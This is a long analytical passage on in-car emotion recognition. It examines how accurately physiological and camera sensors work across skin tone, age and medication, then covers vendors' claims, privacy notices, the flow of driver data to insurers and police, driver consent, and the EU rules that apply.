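As with pictures of the face, near-infrared light should narrow the gap in accuracy between skin tones. But blood flow changes near-infrared light less than it changes green light, which weakens the pulse signal for everyone. Nowara and colleagues knew of no public near-infrared dataset large and diverse enough to test whether the narrower gap is worth the weaker signal.

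*MS-rPPG* (2026) describes a network that estimates heart rate from colour and near-infrared video together. In cars, the network was more accurate than earlier methods. One of the two test sets contains recordings of 18 passengers, only two of them women.

In *Optimize-at-Capture*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded 48 drivers on real roads with an ordinary colour camera. To adjust the exposure to the driver's face, their system takes one picture with a short exposure and one with a longer exposure, fits a straight line through the two brightness readings, and calculates the exposure that would bring the face to a brightness of 140 on a scale of 0 to 255. This adjustment reduced the average heart-rate error from 14.1 to 7.79 beats per minute and raised the success rate from 24.9% to 57.2%. An error of 7.79 beats per minute would still hide a five-beat rise in an annoyed driver's heart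 rate.

Wang and colleagues do not break down their main results by skin tone. Setting the exposure by the face should help darker-skinned drivers in good light, but less so in a tunnel. If a light face takes 20 milliseconds to reach a brightness of 140, a face that reflects half as much light would take 40. The camera takes 45 pictures a second, which leaves at most 22 milliseconds for each, so the darker face would stay underexposed.

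Radar and electrodes avoid this problem because they don't use light. In *CardiacMamba*, a 2025 paper on combining video with radio waves, the error differed by 0.26 between light and dark skin. The next best system had a gap about 0.4 larger, so the improvement is small in absolute terms. These results don't come from moving cars, but in *PhysDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 drivers with colour video, near-infrared video and radar at the same time, so the three sensors can be compared on the same people in traffic.

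In the review by Maleki Varnosfaderani and colleagues, one steering-wheel radar had heart-rate correlations of 0.92 for men and 0.88 for women, but its developers tested it on two people in a stationary car.

### Differences in skin conductance

Electrodes measure skin conductance without light, so melanin doesn't block the signal. But American laboratories have repeatedly measured lower average skin conductance in Black participants than in white participants. Conductance also tends to fall with age as fewer sweat glands respond.

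Researchers have offered both physical and social explanations for the racial difference. The outer layer of skin may differ in thickness or structure, or fewer sweat glands may be active. Black participants may also react differently to a laboratory run by white experimenters, or to electric shocks and loud noises if they distrust the people administering them. Long-term stress from discrimination is another possibility. A physical difference would also affect sensor readings in a car, but a reaction to the experimenter would not.

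Some people in every group show very little skin conductance response. Estimates for healthy adults usually range from 5% to 25%, depending on the stimulus and the smallest rise counted as a response. Drugs that reduce sweating, including some antidepressants and bladder medicines, can also cause this. A system that relied on skin conductance would classify these drivers as calm in almost any situation.

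Laboratories often exclude non-responders from their analysis. That makes sense in an experiment on how people learn fear, but it overstates the accuracy a carmaker could expect. If 10% of drivers don't respond, a system that detects 80% of stressful moments in everyone else would detect about 72% overall if it detected none in the non-responders. Excluding these people can also hide differences between groups, as can excluding unreadable faces. No driving study appears to have compared skin conductance across racial groups.

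### Age, illness and medication

Heart-rate variability differs more between healthy people than it usually changes with stress. It also falls with age. RMSSD, a measure of this variability, is roughly half as high in people in their sixties as in people in their twenties. A car that treats any RMSSD below 25 milliseconds as a sign of stress would correctly classify a relaxed 25-year-old with a typical value of 45 as not stressed, but would classify a relaxed 68-year-old with a value of 22 as stressed on every trip.

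Illness and medication can push the reading either way. The effects below come from clinical research, not from drivers, and they vary between people:

| Condition or drug | Usual effect on the heartbeat | Likely error with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder | Irregular, with very high variability | Stress missed |
| Late pregnancy | Faster, with lower variability | False stress alerts |
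| Beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease | Slower, often with higher variability | Stress missed |
| Stimulants, such as some ADHD medicines | Faster, often with lower variability | False stress alerts |
| Pacemaker firing at a steady rate | Almost no variability | False stress alerts |

A better sensor can't correct these errors, because the heartbeats themselves are irregular or unusually regular. In the earlier example, intervals of 800, 810, 790 and 805 milliseconds gave an RMSSD of about 16 milliseconds. If one beat comes early and a pause follows, which also happens in healthy hearts, the intervals might be 800, 500, 1,100 and 805. RMSSD then rises to about 423 milliseconds, although the average heart rate is still 75 beats per minute. Software can discard an occasional early beat, but in atrial fibrillation nearly every interval is irregular, so discarding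 them would leave almost nothing to measure.

The people in the wristband studies were mostly too young and healthy to show such problems. Hung and colleagues excluded anyone with a rhythm disorder or on beta blockers, and Mulholland and colleagues excluded people on any medicine that alters heart rate. The average age was about 25 in both studies and 23 in the study by Kostrna and colleagues. These studies are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a wristband would be on a 70-year-old with heart disease.

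Maleki Varnosfaderani and colleagues describe a test of seat sensors on ten people who had suffered a major cardiac event. The patients sat in a simulator that did not move. Cardiologists rated the recordings made through clothing as worse than conventional ones, though they often reached the same or nearly the same assessment from both. In another test, seat electrodes detected the electrical pulses of 20 patients' pacemakers with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.88.

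### Calibration to one driver

Personal calibration, described earlier for faces, can also replace a fixed threshold for bodily signals. The system records the driver for a while, calculates the average *m* and the standard deviation *s* of each measure, and converts every new reading *x* into a personal score:

z = (x − m) / s

Suppose a young driver's RMSSD averages 60 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 12, and an older driver's averages 22 with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 36 for the first driver and 14 for the second are each two standard deviations below that driver's own average, so both score −2 and the system would treat them as equally unusual. A fixed threshold of 25 would miss the first reading and flag the second driver even on an average day.

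The best figures from real roads come from Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, whose grouped classifiers were 7 to 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones. The method needed stretches of each drive already labelled as stressed, so a carmaker can probably expect a smaller gain.

Measuring a person's baseline can't make up for a weak or missing bodily response. Beta blockers limit how much the heart speeds up under stress, so there is less change to detect even when the baseline average is correct. For non-responders, the formula can make readings less accurate. Their skin conductance hardly varies, so *s* is tiny, and dividing by it turns electrode noise into what looks like strong emotion.

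Baselines also go out of date. A driver who starts taking a beta blocker may seem unusually calm until the system updates the baseline. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* warns that blood pressure devices can show similarly misleading trends after a change of treatment. Frequent updates shorten the period of error, but a system that updates every week could come to treat a month of severe stress as normal.

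Calibration requires the car to keep a bodily profile of each driver and to recognise who is driving, since people who share a car need separate baselines. The formula needs only an average and a standard deviation for each signal, not raw recordings, and the car could store these figures locally. But a system that updates the profile has to keep collecting readings, and a series of old averages can itself reveal changes in a driver's health. A resting pulse that rises over several months while heart rate variability falls might indicate a pregnancy, and a sudden drop in pulse might indicate a new heart medicine.

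## What production cars collect and where the data goes

At the CES technology fair in January 2026, companies showed in-car systems that track occupants' heart rates and emotions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kia announced a similar system in 2018, but there is still little public evidence that drivers can buy a car that reads emotions. Millions of cars already have a camera pointed at the driver, mainly to detect drowsiness and distraction. Emotion software could use the same cameras and could send its output over the internet connection that carmakers already use to collect data.

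### Smart Eye and Affectiva

The Swedish company Smart Eye is a leading supplier of driver monitoring software. In 2021 it paid $73.5 million for Affectiva, an MIT Media Lab spin-off that had developed software for reading emotions, according to Korosec's *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*.

Smart Eye offers Affectiva's technology to carmakers. Its *Interior Sensing AI* (2025), a brochure for CES 2026, lists facial expression analysis as a way to gauge occupants' mood and their reactions to music or video. Its *Welcome to the World of Affectiva's Emotion Sensing AI* (2025) advertises nine emotional states and more than 20 classifiers for facial expressions, such as a furrowed brow.

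Smart Eye's *Annual Report 2025* gives a narrower account of what the company has already sold. Its automotive chapter covers distraction, drowsiness, impairment, and the monitoring of occupants and the cabin. The report places emotion analysis under a separate research business, whose customers use it to study how audiences react to advertisements. Smart Eye's technology was in more than 3 million cars at the end of 2025, but this is not a count of cars with emotion recognition.

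Facial expression analysis would be part of Smart Eye's newer product, which monitors the whole cabin. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Smart Eye expected such systems to grow "from low levels" in 2026. By August 2026, Smart Eye (2026) had reported orders for 18 car models from four carmakers. For the latest three models, due to enter production in 2029, it named functions such as detecting child seats and feet on the dashboard. It did not say whether any of the 18 models would analyse emotions.

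A carmaker could presumably add emotion recognition to cars it has already sold by updating their software. Smart Eye's detector for alcohol impairment needs no sensor beyond the existing driver monitoring camera, and the company supports cars with software updates after production starts. Many more cars will have a suitable camera because the EU requires driver monitoring in new vehicles.

### Hyundai, NIO and other carmakers

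Hyundai Motor Group, which includes Kia, has announced several emotion systems. Kia (2018) presented Real-time Emotion Adaptive Driving (READ) ahead of CES 2019. It was meant to assess passengers' emotions from bodily signals and adjust the cabin accordingly, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. In 2020 the group tested a child-sized electric car at a hospital in Barcelona. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Develops Emotion Recognition 'LittleBig Emotion'* says the car sprayed soap bubbles as it took young patients to treatment. In 2024 the group's parts maker announced cabin lighting that responds to stress estimated from heartbeat and blinking, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Mobis 'Smart Lighting' Reacting to Driver's Situation and Mood*.

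Hyundai Motor Group (2026) plans to put its Pleos Connect dashboard system in about 20 million vehicles by 2030. Its description of the system does not mention emotion recognition. It describes a voice assistant, Gleo AI, that can carry out several commands at once, search the web and work out which seat a speaker is in. The company plans more services "tailored to individual driver characteristics", which could one day include mood.

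The Chinese carmaker NIO sells cars with an assistant called NOMI, which has a small moving head on the dashboard. NIO's *Our Future Smart Cars Will Be Embodied Digital Assistants* says NOMI will recognise who is speaking and what mood they are in. The company also calls NOMI's software an "emotion engine". But NIO's *The History Behind NOMI* describes speech software and motors that make the head's movements look emotional, which can work without detecting how the driver feels.

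Claims about other Chinese cars are harder to check. *ai正在偷偷记录你的情绪* ("AI is secretly recording your emotions"; 底盘观察社, 2026), a self-published article, describes assistants that speak more slowly and simply when the driver sounds agitated, but it names no models and gives no test results.

*In cars (are we really safest of all?)* (McStay and Urquhart, 2022) states that Ford, Porsche, Audi, Hyundai, Toyota, Volkswagen and Jaguar, among others, had deployed emotion tracking. It does not name the car models, so it is hard to tell whether the systems were in cars on sale or only in demonstrations. Even "production-ready", the phrase used in S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Forvia and Smart Eye join forces on innovative Emotion AI demo* (2024), means only that a carmaker could order the system.

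### Fleet cameras

Smart Eye also sells a complete camera system, AIS, for lorries and other commercial vehicles. The company delivered more than 10,000 units in 2025, and the fleet management company Optix is fitting AIS to over 4,000 vehicles. AIS detects distraction, drowsiness and impairment, and can connect to the cloud, where fleet operators can follow trends across their vehicles. Smart Eye does not list emotion among the system's functions, but if AIS did label emotions, those labels could reach the driver's employer through the same connection.

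The table summarises the status of these systems.

| System | What it responds to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kia READ | Passengers' bodily signals | Announced for CES 2019; no production car known |
| Hyundai's child-sized car | Young patients' emotions | Hospital pilot |
| Hyundai Mobis lighting | Heartbeat and blinking | Announced in 2024; no production car known |
| Smart Eye facial expression analysis | Occupants' faces | Offered to carmakers; no car named |
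| NIO NOMI | Speech, with mood recognition promised | Assistant on sale; mood recognition unconfirmed |
| Hyundai Gleo AI | Spoken commands | Launched in 2026; no emotion function listed |
| Smart Eye AIS | Distraction, drowsiness and impairment | In commercial fleets; no emotion function listed |

### Suppliers' claims about accuracy

Neither of Smart Eye's CES brochures gives an accuracy figure for emotion recognition, and no one appears to have published an independent field test of it in a production car.

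Doerfler and Stark, in *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems*, examined patents, technical papers and advertising from Smart Eye, Affectiva and Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars. They found that the companies treated the amount of data they had collected as proof of accuracy and presented basic-emotion theory as settled, although psychologists dispute it.

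In its 2021 annual report, quoted by Doerfler and Stark, Smart Eye reported 12 million videos of faces, filmed in over 90 countries, and more than 40,000 hours of driving data from over 6,000 people. Academic researchers have far less data. The Chongqing road study, for example, recorded less than 40 hours. A larger and more varied collection could well produce a better model, particularly for groups that are rare in public datasets.

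But the size of a collection doesn't show how often the model is right. If observers labelled the videos by how people looked, a model could learn the observers' mistakes, however many videos it trained on. Many of the videos probably also show people watching advertisements, since that is Affectiva's main market, and people behave differently when watching a screen than when driving.

Smart Eye could use this collection to answer some of the open questions about bias. For example, it could test its software on 3,000 men and 3,000 women who were not in the training data. If accuracy varied between people as much as it did in KMU-FED, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups would be 10.54 × √(1/3,000 + 1/3,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap of less than one percentage point, although the result would still depend on the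 quality of the labels.

Patents are also poor evidence of what a car can do. Affectiva's 2019 patent covers the analysis of grunts, sighs and yawns, and a Cerence patent covers skin conductance sensors on the steering wheel. A company may patent an idea it never builds, so Doerfler and Stark treat patents partly as speculative fiction about the future a company wants.

Smart Eye says it is working on warnings that combine the driver's behaviour with speed and steering to reduce false alerts. Using this context is sensible, but the company describes it for driver monitoring in general, not for emotion recognition.

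### What privacy notices allow

Carmakers' privacy notices set out what the companies may collect, which can be much more than their cars collect today. The most thorough public review of these notices is *Privacy Nightmare on Wheels* (2023), for which the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, spent over 600 hours examining the notices of 25 car brands. The review includes facial expressions among the data that brands could collect.

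The most relevant category of data here is inferences, which are new data that a company derives from other data, as when an emotion system labels a picture of a face "angry". Mozilla's *What Data Does My Car Collect About Me* found that 22 of the 25 brands mentioned making inferences about people, and nine said they might sell them. These inferences were mostly about things like preferences and interests, but a mood label could fall under the same clause.

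A notice can also permit the collection of emotion data without using the word "emotion". Honda's notice included "personal information" as defined in a section of California's civil code. That definition covers any information that relates to a particular person, which would include a record of a driver's mood.

Other notices showed how widely a company could share data and how hard it could be to refuse. Mozilla's *It's Official* describes these terms as they stood in 2023:

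- Hyundai said it would comply with "lawful requests, whether formal or informal" from the authorities.
- Tesla let owners stop the collection of vehicle data, but warned that this could lead to "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability".
- Kia said it could collect information about a person's "sex life".

Kia's notice, for example, allows the company to collect more than it says it collects. In 2026 a Kia spokesman told the BBC the company had never collected data on drivers' sex lives or health, and that the notice mentioned them only to match California's definition of sensitive data. He also said Kia shared data with insurers only if drivers opted in. CleanTechnica's *Mozilla Foundation Condemns Data Collection By Cars* (2026), which retells the BBC report, adds that Kia did not explain which sensitive data it does collect. Drivers therefore can't tell from the notice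 what their car records.

Mozilla's counts are now three years old, and some brands may have changed their terms. Resale has since become better documented. In May 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $12.75 million over the sale of Californians' driving data. CleanTechnica reports that carmakers' policies still mention facial expressions.

### From the camera to an insurer or the police

In a car with emotion recognition, the camera first produces raw video of the driver. Smart Eye recommends a two-megapixel sensor running at 30 frames per second, which produces 60 megabytes per second if each pixel takes one byte. Software then reduces each frame to features, such as the 56 numbers in Valergaki and colleagues' stress model, and finally to a label such as "angry".

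| Stage | Assumption | Data per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 2 million bytes per frame, uncompressed | 216 gigabytes |
| Facial features | 56 numbers of 4 bytes per frame | 24 megabytes |
| Inferred emotion | One 50-byte entry every 20 seconds | 9 kilobytes |

Sending and storing all the raw video would be expensive, even after compression, so carmakers have a financial reason to discard it. They have almost no financial reason to discard the emotion labels, because a year of labels for someone who drives an hour a day would take up about 3.3 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph.

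The car could then log the emotion label with the time, speed and location. If the driver has signed in, the log can be tied to a named account. Smart Eye added iris recognition to its in-car software in 2025, so the camera that estimates a person's mood could also identify the person. The car could then upload the log to the manufacturer's cloud.

Voice data may leave the car before it is analyzed for emotion. A NIO representative told Automotive Interiors World that the car handled some of the language processing for NOMI, its voice assistant, but that most of it took place in the cloud. If an assistant estimated mood on the same servers, the driver's words would have to leave the car first.

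Data can go from the manufacturer's cloud to suppliers and brokers. Smart Eye says that fleets' use of AIS gives it operational data for improving the system. Mozilla found that High Mobility, which sells access to vehicle data, advertised heart rate and driver fatigue among its data categories and had partnerships with nine of the 25 car brands. This shows that a broker saw a market for heart rate data, but it doesn't prove that any of those brands supplied it.

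Insurers are among the biggest buyers of car data, and some use it to charge certain drivers more, according to CleanTechnica. An insurer might treat frequent anger as a sign of risk. Police could get a driver's emotion log by asking for it, since 14 of the 25 brands told customers in 2023 that they could share data with the government or police on request. American police can also buy car data when they can't get a search warrant, according to CleanTechnica.

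No public case appears to show an emotion label reaching an insurer or the police. But driving data has already reached data brokers that serve insurers, and adding an emotion label would take only a few more bytes per record.

Anyone who received the data would also receive its errors. The system in the earlier example, with 95% specificity, produced about nine false alerts an hour, so someone who drove for an hour a day would accumulate more than 3,000 false "angry" entries in a year. Each error might only briefly change the lighting in the car, but an insurer that obtained the entries could take them as evidence of a bad temper.

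### Technical safeguards

The most common safeguard is to process images inside the car, as Smart Eye says its alcohol detection does. Because the video never reaches a server, hackers can't steal it from there and the carmaker's staff can't watch it. This matters because Mozilla found recent leaks, hacks or breaches at 17 of the 25 brands it reviewed, including Toyota, which had exposed data on 2.15 million users over ten years.

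Processing data in the car does not guarantee that the results stay there. McStay and Urquhart interviewed 13 experts about in-car sensing and found many sceptical of the industry's claim that the data stays local. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert, pointed out that the cars are connected and feared that personal information would leave the car without the driver's consent.

Deleting each frame after analysis keeps the images from anyone who later gets hold of the car, such as a thief, a police investigator or the next owner. Marie writes in *Your new car is spying on you* that EU rules already require driver monitoring data to be deleted immediately. Deletion protects people only if the car also deletes copies, including any clips kept for finding software faults or investigating crashes.

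Deleting data can't stop someone from watching or listening live. Daniel (2026), in *Tech in cars can be used to snoop on you*, reports that the Dutch intelligence service has warned that hostile states could use cars to spy on people, including by switching on microphones remotely. A physical camera shutter or microphone switch would protect people better, although closing the shutter would also disable the drowsiness warning. Encryption protects stored data if someone removes the car's memory, but Mozilla could not confirm that any of the 25 brands encrypted all the personal information stored in the car.

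Another option is to send only the inferred emotion. This hides the driver's face, any passengers and anything else the camera captured, but not the emotion, which may be the most sensitive part. A record that a particular account holder was angry at 8:14 is personal data even without the image, because it is about an identifiable person, and it can be personal data even if the inference is wrong.

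Deleting the video also makes the label harder to challenge. A driver labeled "angry" while squinting at the sun could use the video to show the mistake, but once the car has deleted it, only the label and a confidence score remain. Keeping all the video would create a much larger privacy risk, so a better solution is not to use such labels for decisions about insurance or employment.

Cavoukian recommends removing names and other identifiers as soon as a system collects the data. This helps if the remaining data can't identify the driver, but a log that begins at the same house every morning and ends at the same office probably can. Averages across many drivers are safer. The share of 500 drivers who seemed stressed at a junction could help a city redesign it and would reveal very little about any one of them. But if only one driver used the junction, the average would reveal that driver's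 result.

The strongest protection is to use each emotion label immediately and keep no record of it. A car can dim its lights or delay a phone call without storing the reason. Calibrating the system to a driver still requires a stored baseline, but the car could encrypt it and let the driver erase it. The carmaker would then have no emotion history to sell, leak or hand over to the police.

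## What drivers and passengers know, accept and can refuse

Drivers can refuse emotion recognition only if they know the car has it and can switch it off without losing something they need. Hardly any surveys of drivers cover emotion recognition itself, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, one trial in a parked car and surveys about other kinds of monitoring.

### Disagreement among experts

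Between March and July 2020, McStay and Urquhart interviewed 13 people for about an hour each. The participants were developers, consultants, academics, an EU policymaker and specialists in privacy and insurance. McStay and Urquhart grouped the answers under the themes of safety, data flow, context, trust and governance. Five of the 13 worked on P7014, a technical standard for machines that respond to emotion, and nobody took part simply as a driver. The interviews therefore show what specialists expected and feared rather than what the public would accept.

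The interviewees disagreed about whether cars should detect anger. Seth Grimes, a consultant on emotional AI, called it "dumb" to try to prevent road rage or crashes by detecting anger or drowsiness, and saw it as a solution developed before there was a market for it. Ken Bell, another consultant, thought cars could usefully detect anger and calm the driver, although he acknowledged the hype. Gary Burnett, who studies human factors in transport, said the goal was to encourage positive emotions but warned that trying to do so might distract drivers.

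Grimes was wrong about the market for drowsiness detection, which the EU now requires in new cars. His doubts about anger detection have proved more accurate. There is little public evidence that any production car detects anger, and strong anger is so rare on the road that most warnings would be false.

Bell also suggested judging these systems by whose interests they serve. He calls it nudging when the car influences drivers for their own benefit, and sludging when it manipulates them for the system owner's ends. The same message could be either. A suggestion to stop for coffee helps a tired driver, but the driver might view it differently if a café chain had paid for it.

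Many interviewees doubted that data stays in the car. McStay and Urquhart explain that a car can keep an inference after deleting the data behind it. For example, it might delete the driver's image and heart rate at once but keep a record that it switched to upbeat music because the driver seemed tired. Burnett expected manufacturers to use such data for marketing and product development but keep it from other companies. This might give drivers a little protection from those companies, but it wouldn't limit what the manufacturer does with the data.

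### Acceptance by purpose

The most direct evidence on acceptance concerns people's comfort with sharing their emotion data. For *What If Your Car Would Care?*, Braun, Li and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked at BMW, recruited 33 owners of premium cars in China and 32 in Germany. Each person spent about 90 minutes trying 20 functions in a parked car, where a camera and Affectiva's software read their expressions. Before and after the session, the researchers asked whether participants would share their emotion data with the company if it added value to the car's interface. Agreement rose from 79% to 82% in China and from 84% to 91% in Germany.

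The groups were so small that the increase amounts to one more person in China and two more in Germany. The question was also based on the assumption that sharing would bring a benefit. Only two of the 65 participants had encountered emotion detection before, and Braun and colleagues suspected that its novelty might have raised the ratings.

Participants in both countries most wanted the navigation functions, which suggested routes and parking places where other drivers had been happy or less frustrated. These functions work only if many drivers upload data about their emotions and locations. A playlist that responds to mood could run entirely inside the car, but participants wanted it less.

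People often want the safety benefits of these systems but dislike being recorded. *Beyond the Dashboard* (2024) surveyed people about a system that would adapt its alerts to a distracted driver. Over 80% of respondents expected to feel safer driving with it, but over 60% were uncomfortable with the car recording their voice, and over 67% were uncomfortable with it recording video. If the same people answered both the safety and video questions, at least 47% expected to feel safer and were also uncomfortable being filmed. The questions did not specify what the recordings were for or how the company would handle them, and the researchers think this may explain much of the distrust.

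Patibandla and Greer (2025) surveyed 115 people in the United States for *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment and Distraction*. Respondents preferred eye tracking to more restrictive technology such as alcohol detectors, and many wanted anonymity and local processing. The researchers asked whether people would prefer processing "locally or through the cloud", which assumes that data will be collected. The survey did not cover emotion. Recruitment was partly through research labs and people in technology and education, so the sample may not represent American drivers.

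People's willingness to share data also depends on whether they trust the recipient. Deloitte's *UK drivers among most sceptical globally about AI in cars* reports that 31% of consumers surveyed in the US, 30% in the UK and 26% in Germany trusted no organisation with their vehicle data. Respondents were more willing to share it for safety and security services. People might well be more reluctant to share emotion data than the ordinary vehicle data in this survey.

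The evidence on sharing data with insurers comes mainly from interviews. Li, Yu and Yang interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 34 about cabin sensors for *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (2026). Some would share driving data for a lower premium. One who already did so was not worried because she considered herself a responsible driver. Her reasoning applies less well to emotion data, because driving responsibly does not prevent software from misreading a driver's expression.

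No survey appears to have asked drivers whether they would accept advertising based on their emotions. The nearest evidence is *Emotional AI Survey, UK*, a 2022 British survey of 2,068 adults that covered ten uses of emotion recognition, including transport. McStay, Bakir and colleagues (2023) introduced the subject as "technologies that try to measure and understand emotions", which does not assume the technology works.

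*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that large majorities in this survey worried about manipulation through social media and through toys that respond to children's emotions. The researchers chose these two uses because people in ten earlier focus groups had repeatedly raised them. The groups had also discussed transport, which prompted less concern about manipulation. Concern might grow if a car used a driver's mood to sell things.

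### Stated and actual behaviour

Nearly all of these results describe what people say they would do. Researchers have not published how many drivers leave emotion recognition on in their own cars when they have a real choice.

Some of the people Li, Yu and Yang interviewed said they protected themselves from cabin sensors. One had bought a cover for the camera in his electric car, and four wore face masks in ride-hailing cars with cameras. Others avoided sensitive conversations, and one chose not to buy or ride in cars with cabin sensors. These accounts are closer to observed behaviour than answers about an imaginary car, but the researchers did not check them and may have encouraged them by describing the sensors' privacy risks during the interviews.

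*Choosing a new vehicle*, a survey report by the British road safety charity Brake, gives an idea of how many people switch off a feature they dislike. In the survey, 10.9% of respondents said they had switched off intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or slows the car. The others didn't necessarily approve of it, since some may not have known how to turn it off or whether they were allowed to. When asked about insurance, 24.1% said theirs required them to keep certain safety features on, and another 32.9% were unsure.

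People may also accept a sensor because they underestimate what it can reveal. Many of the people Li, Yu and Yang interviewed were particularly wary of cameras and microphones, and several considered heart rate and breathing less sensitive. Most did not realise that bodily signals can reveal illness or habits. Their greater willingness to share heart-rate data than camera images is therefore weak evidence of informed consent.

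### Obstacles to consent

The buyer has the best chance to read the terms but may not learn what the car contains. Several of Li, Yu and Yang's interviewees said that manufacturers and dealers advertise features without explaining the sensors behind them. For example, a dealer might praise fatigue detection without mentioning the camera or heart rate monitor it uses. Buyers also cannot give informed consent at purchase to emotion software that the manufacturer adds in a later update.

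Passengers usually see no terms, and objecting can be awkward. One driver recalled a passenger noticing the cabin camera and asking, "Are you monitoring me?" The driver did not know but tried to reassure him. Three interviewees had ridden in cars with sensors despite their discomfort because their companions preferred those cars.

Emotion recognition could also reveal a driver's feelings to passengers. An interviewee complained that everyone in the car hears the alerts and judges the driver, even when they don't know what is happening on the road. If the car told its driver aloud to calm down, passengers would learn that it had classified the driver as angry, whether or not it was right.

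Young children cannot meaningfully consent, so a parent decides for them. Chinese participants in the design work by Braun and colleagues asked for a display of a baby's emotional state. German parents were more sceptical because they could already hear how the baby felt. Some users wanted live video instead, so they could see whether a child was opening the door or swallowing something. Video would address more definite dangers than a mood display would, but it would also create more detailed images of the child.

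People who borrow a car tend to treat its data as the owner's. Interviewees worried less in a relative's car because they trusted that person not to share anything. But the manufacturer may hold a copy that the relative cannot see or delete, and several interviewees were surprised to learn that anyone besides the owner had access. Owners who shared a car worried instead that the other driver might see their data.

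One interviewee often found the names of previous renters' phones in a rental car's Bluetooth settings and wondered what data the car's other sensors had kept. Renters can postpone a private call during a short trip, but this is harder when they have the car for several days. Someone who buys a used car may never have seen the first buyer's agreement, and an emotion recognition system calibrated to the previous driver might still contain that person's emotional baseline.

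People who can change the settings may hesitate to do so. Interviewees feared that switching off one sensor would disable other functions, and Tesla's warning about "reduced functionality", quoted earlier, gives them some reason to. Refusing could also cost money. Gawain Morrison, who founded an emotion-sensing company, told McStay and Urquhart that he expected passengers in hired cars to be able to opt out of in-car selling, perhaps by paying 10% more for the ride.

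For employees, refusing a company car's sensors could mean refusing the job, a greater risk than an extra charge. One interviewee, who drove a company car between worksites, often had lunch in it. She did not want her employer to know that she also made personal calls and sang along to the radio there. Another, who had rented a car from the ride-hailing company he drove for, accepted video because it could settle disputes but would have been uncomfortable with biometric data. A single switch for all the sensors would force drivers like him to give up video evidence to keep their biometric data private.

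Even a working off switch would not stop every inference about a driver's emotions. McStay and Urquhart's interviewees pointed out that a company could guess at aggression from acceleration, engine revs and location, without a camera. Duncan Minty, an insurance specialist, added that insurers can judge people by how closely they resemble others and tolerate some inaccuracy when setting prices. A driver who refused emotion recognition might therefore still pay more because of data from similar drivers who had accepted it.

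### A camera in a loaned Audi

In July 2026 a woman in the United States posted a video about a camera in an Audi Q7 lent to her while her car was being repaired. According to Carscoops' *Woman Says Her Audi Loaner Came With An AI Camera*, it was a large unit on the passenger side of the windscreen, with one lens facing the road and another facing the occupants. She said that it recorded everything, including her voice, and gave spoken warnings when she was speeding or not wearing her seat belt properly. She worked in medicine and felt she could no longer call patients from the car.

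The reports identify the device as a product of Lytx, which mainly supplies commercial fleets, though the Daily Dot's *An Audi Loaner Car Came With a Camera System That Records Audio* (2026) could not independently confirm the model. TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car* (2026) reports that Lytx advertises cameras that can detect phone use, smoking, eating and unfastened seat belts, and can hold up to 400 hours of video. The fleet operator chooses whether they record continuously or only after certain triggers. The woman's video does not show which setting this car used, or who could see or hear the recordings. None of the three reports mentions emotion recognition.

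Carscoops asked Audi whether it was involved, whether customers were told about such cameras and whether they could switch them off. Audi said only that it was looking into the matter. Carscoops thought the dealer had probably installed the device, but nobody had confirmed this.

TechSpot reports that drivers are assumed to consent by driving a car with a driver-monitoring camera. One woman learned of the camera only when she got into the car, when her own was already at the dealer's. She said she would have paid $700 for a rental car to avoid it. She could at least see the device and hear its warnings. If a carmaker added emotion recognition to a small camera already behind the wheel, a borrower might have no reason to suspect it.

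### Ways of asking for consent

Few researchers have tested ways for drivers to give or refuse consent in a car. Braun and colleagues included an opt-in function in their trial and always showed it last, so participants had already tried the other 19 functions. That gave them a better idea of what they were agreeing to than a form at the dealership would. But nobody lost access to a real car's functions by refusing, and the researchers did not compare this opt-in with another design.

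The researchers also tested displays that showed the emotions the car had detected, and participants wanted these least of all. Many found them interesting once or twice but not important in the long run. A driver who ignores such a display will not notice if the system keeps mistaking concentration for anger. A brief notice when the system first starts, with the history available on request, might be more useful than a permanent display.

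Asking for consent before every trip would reach passengers and people borrowing the car who never saw the original terms. But someone who makes two trips a day would see 730 prompts a year and might soon accept them without reading. The car could instead ask only when it detects a new driver or passenger, though this would require some sensing.

A physical shutter is easy to understand, and passengers can see whether it is closed, but it does not block microphones or seat sensors. Separate switches could let people turn off emotion recognition, or stop data from being sent out of the car, while keeping the drowsiness warning on. Li, Yu and Yang propose quick presets and a guest mode for shared cars but have not tested them. They also describe an existing tool that helps renters delete personal data at the end of the rental, which is useful only if renters know that the car has kept it.

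A proper test of whether drivers accept emotion recognition would run in their own cars for several months. Researchers could start with the feature on in half the cars and off in the other half, and give every driver the same switch to change it. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second had it on at the end, the default would explain most of the apparent consent.

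## European Union law on in-car emotion data

Three bodies of EU law apply when a car monitors its driver. Vehicle safety rules require carmakers to fit a distraction warning system and limit the data that system can keep. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates particular uses of AI, including emotion recognition.

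European Union law can require or prohibit the same in-car camera, depending on what the software infers and who uses the result. Four cases illustrate this: a drowsiness camera, a private car that adapts its lighting and music to the driver's mood, a delivery van that warns its driver when it detects anger, and a mood score that a carmaker sends to a motor insurer.

### The camera in every new car

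The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to warn drivers of drowsiness and distraction. A drowsiness warning can work without a camera, for example by analysing steering, but a distraction warning has to follow the driver's gaze, which in practice requires a camera. The distraction requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), and to all newly registered cars since July 2026.

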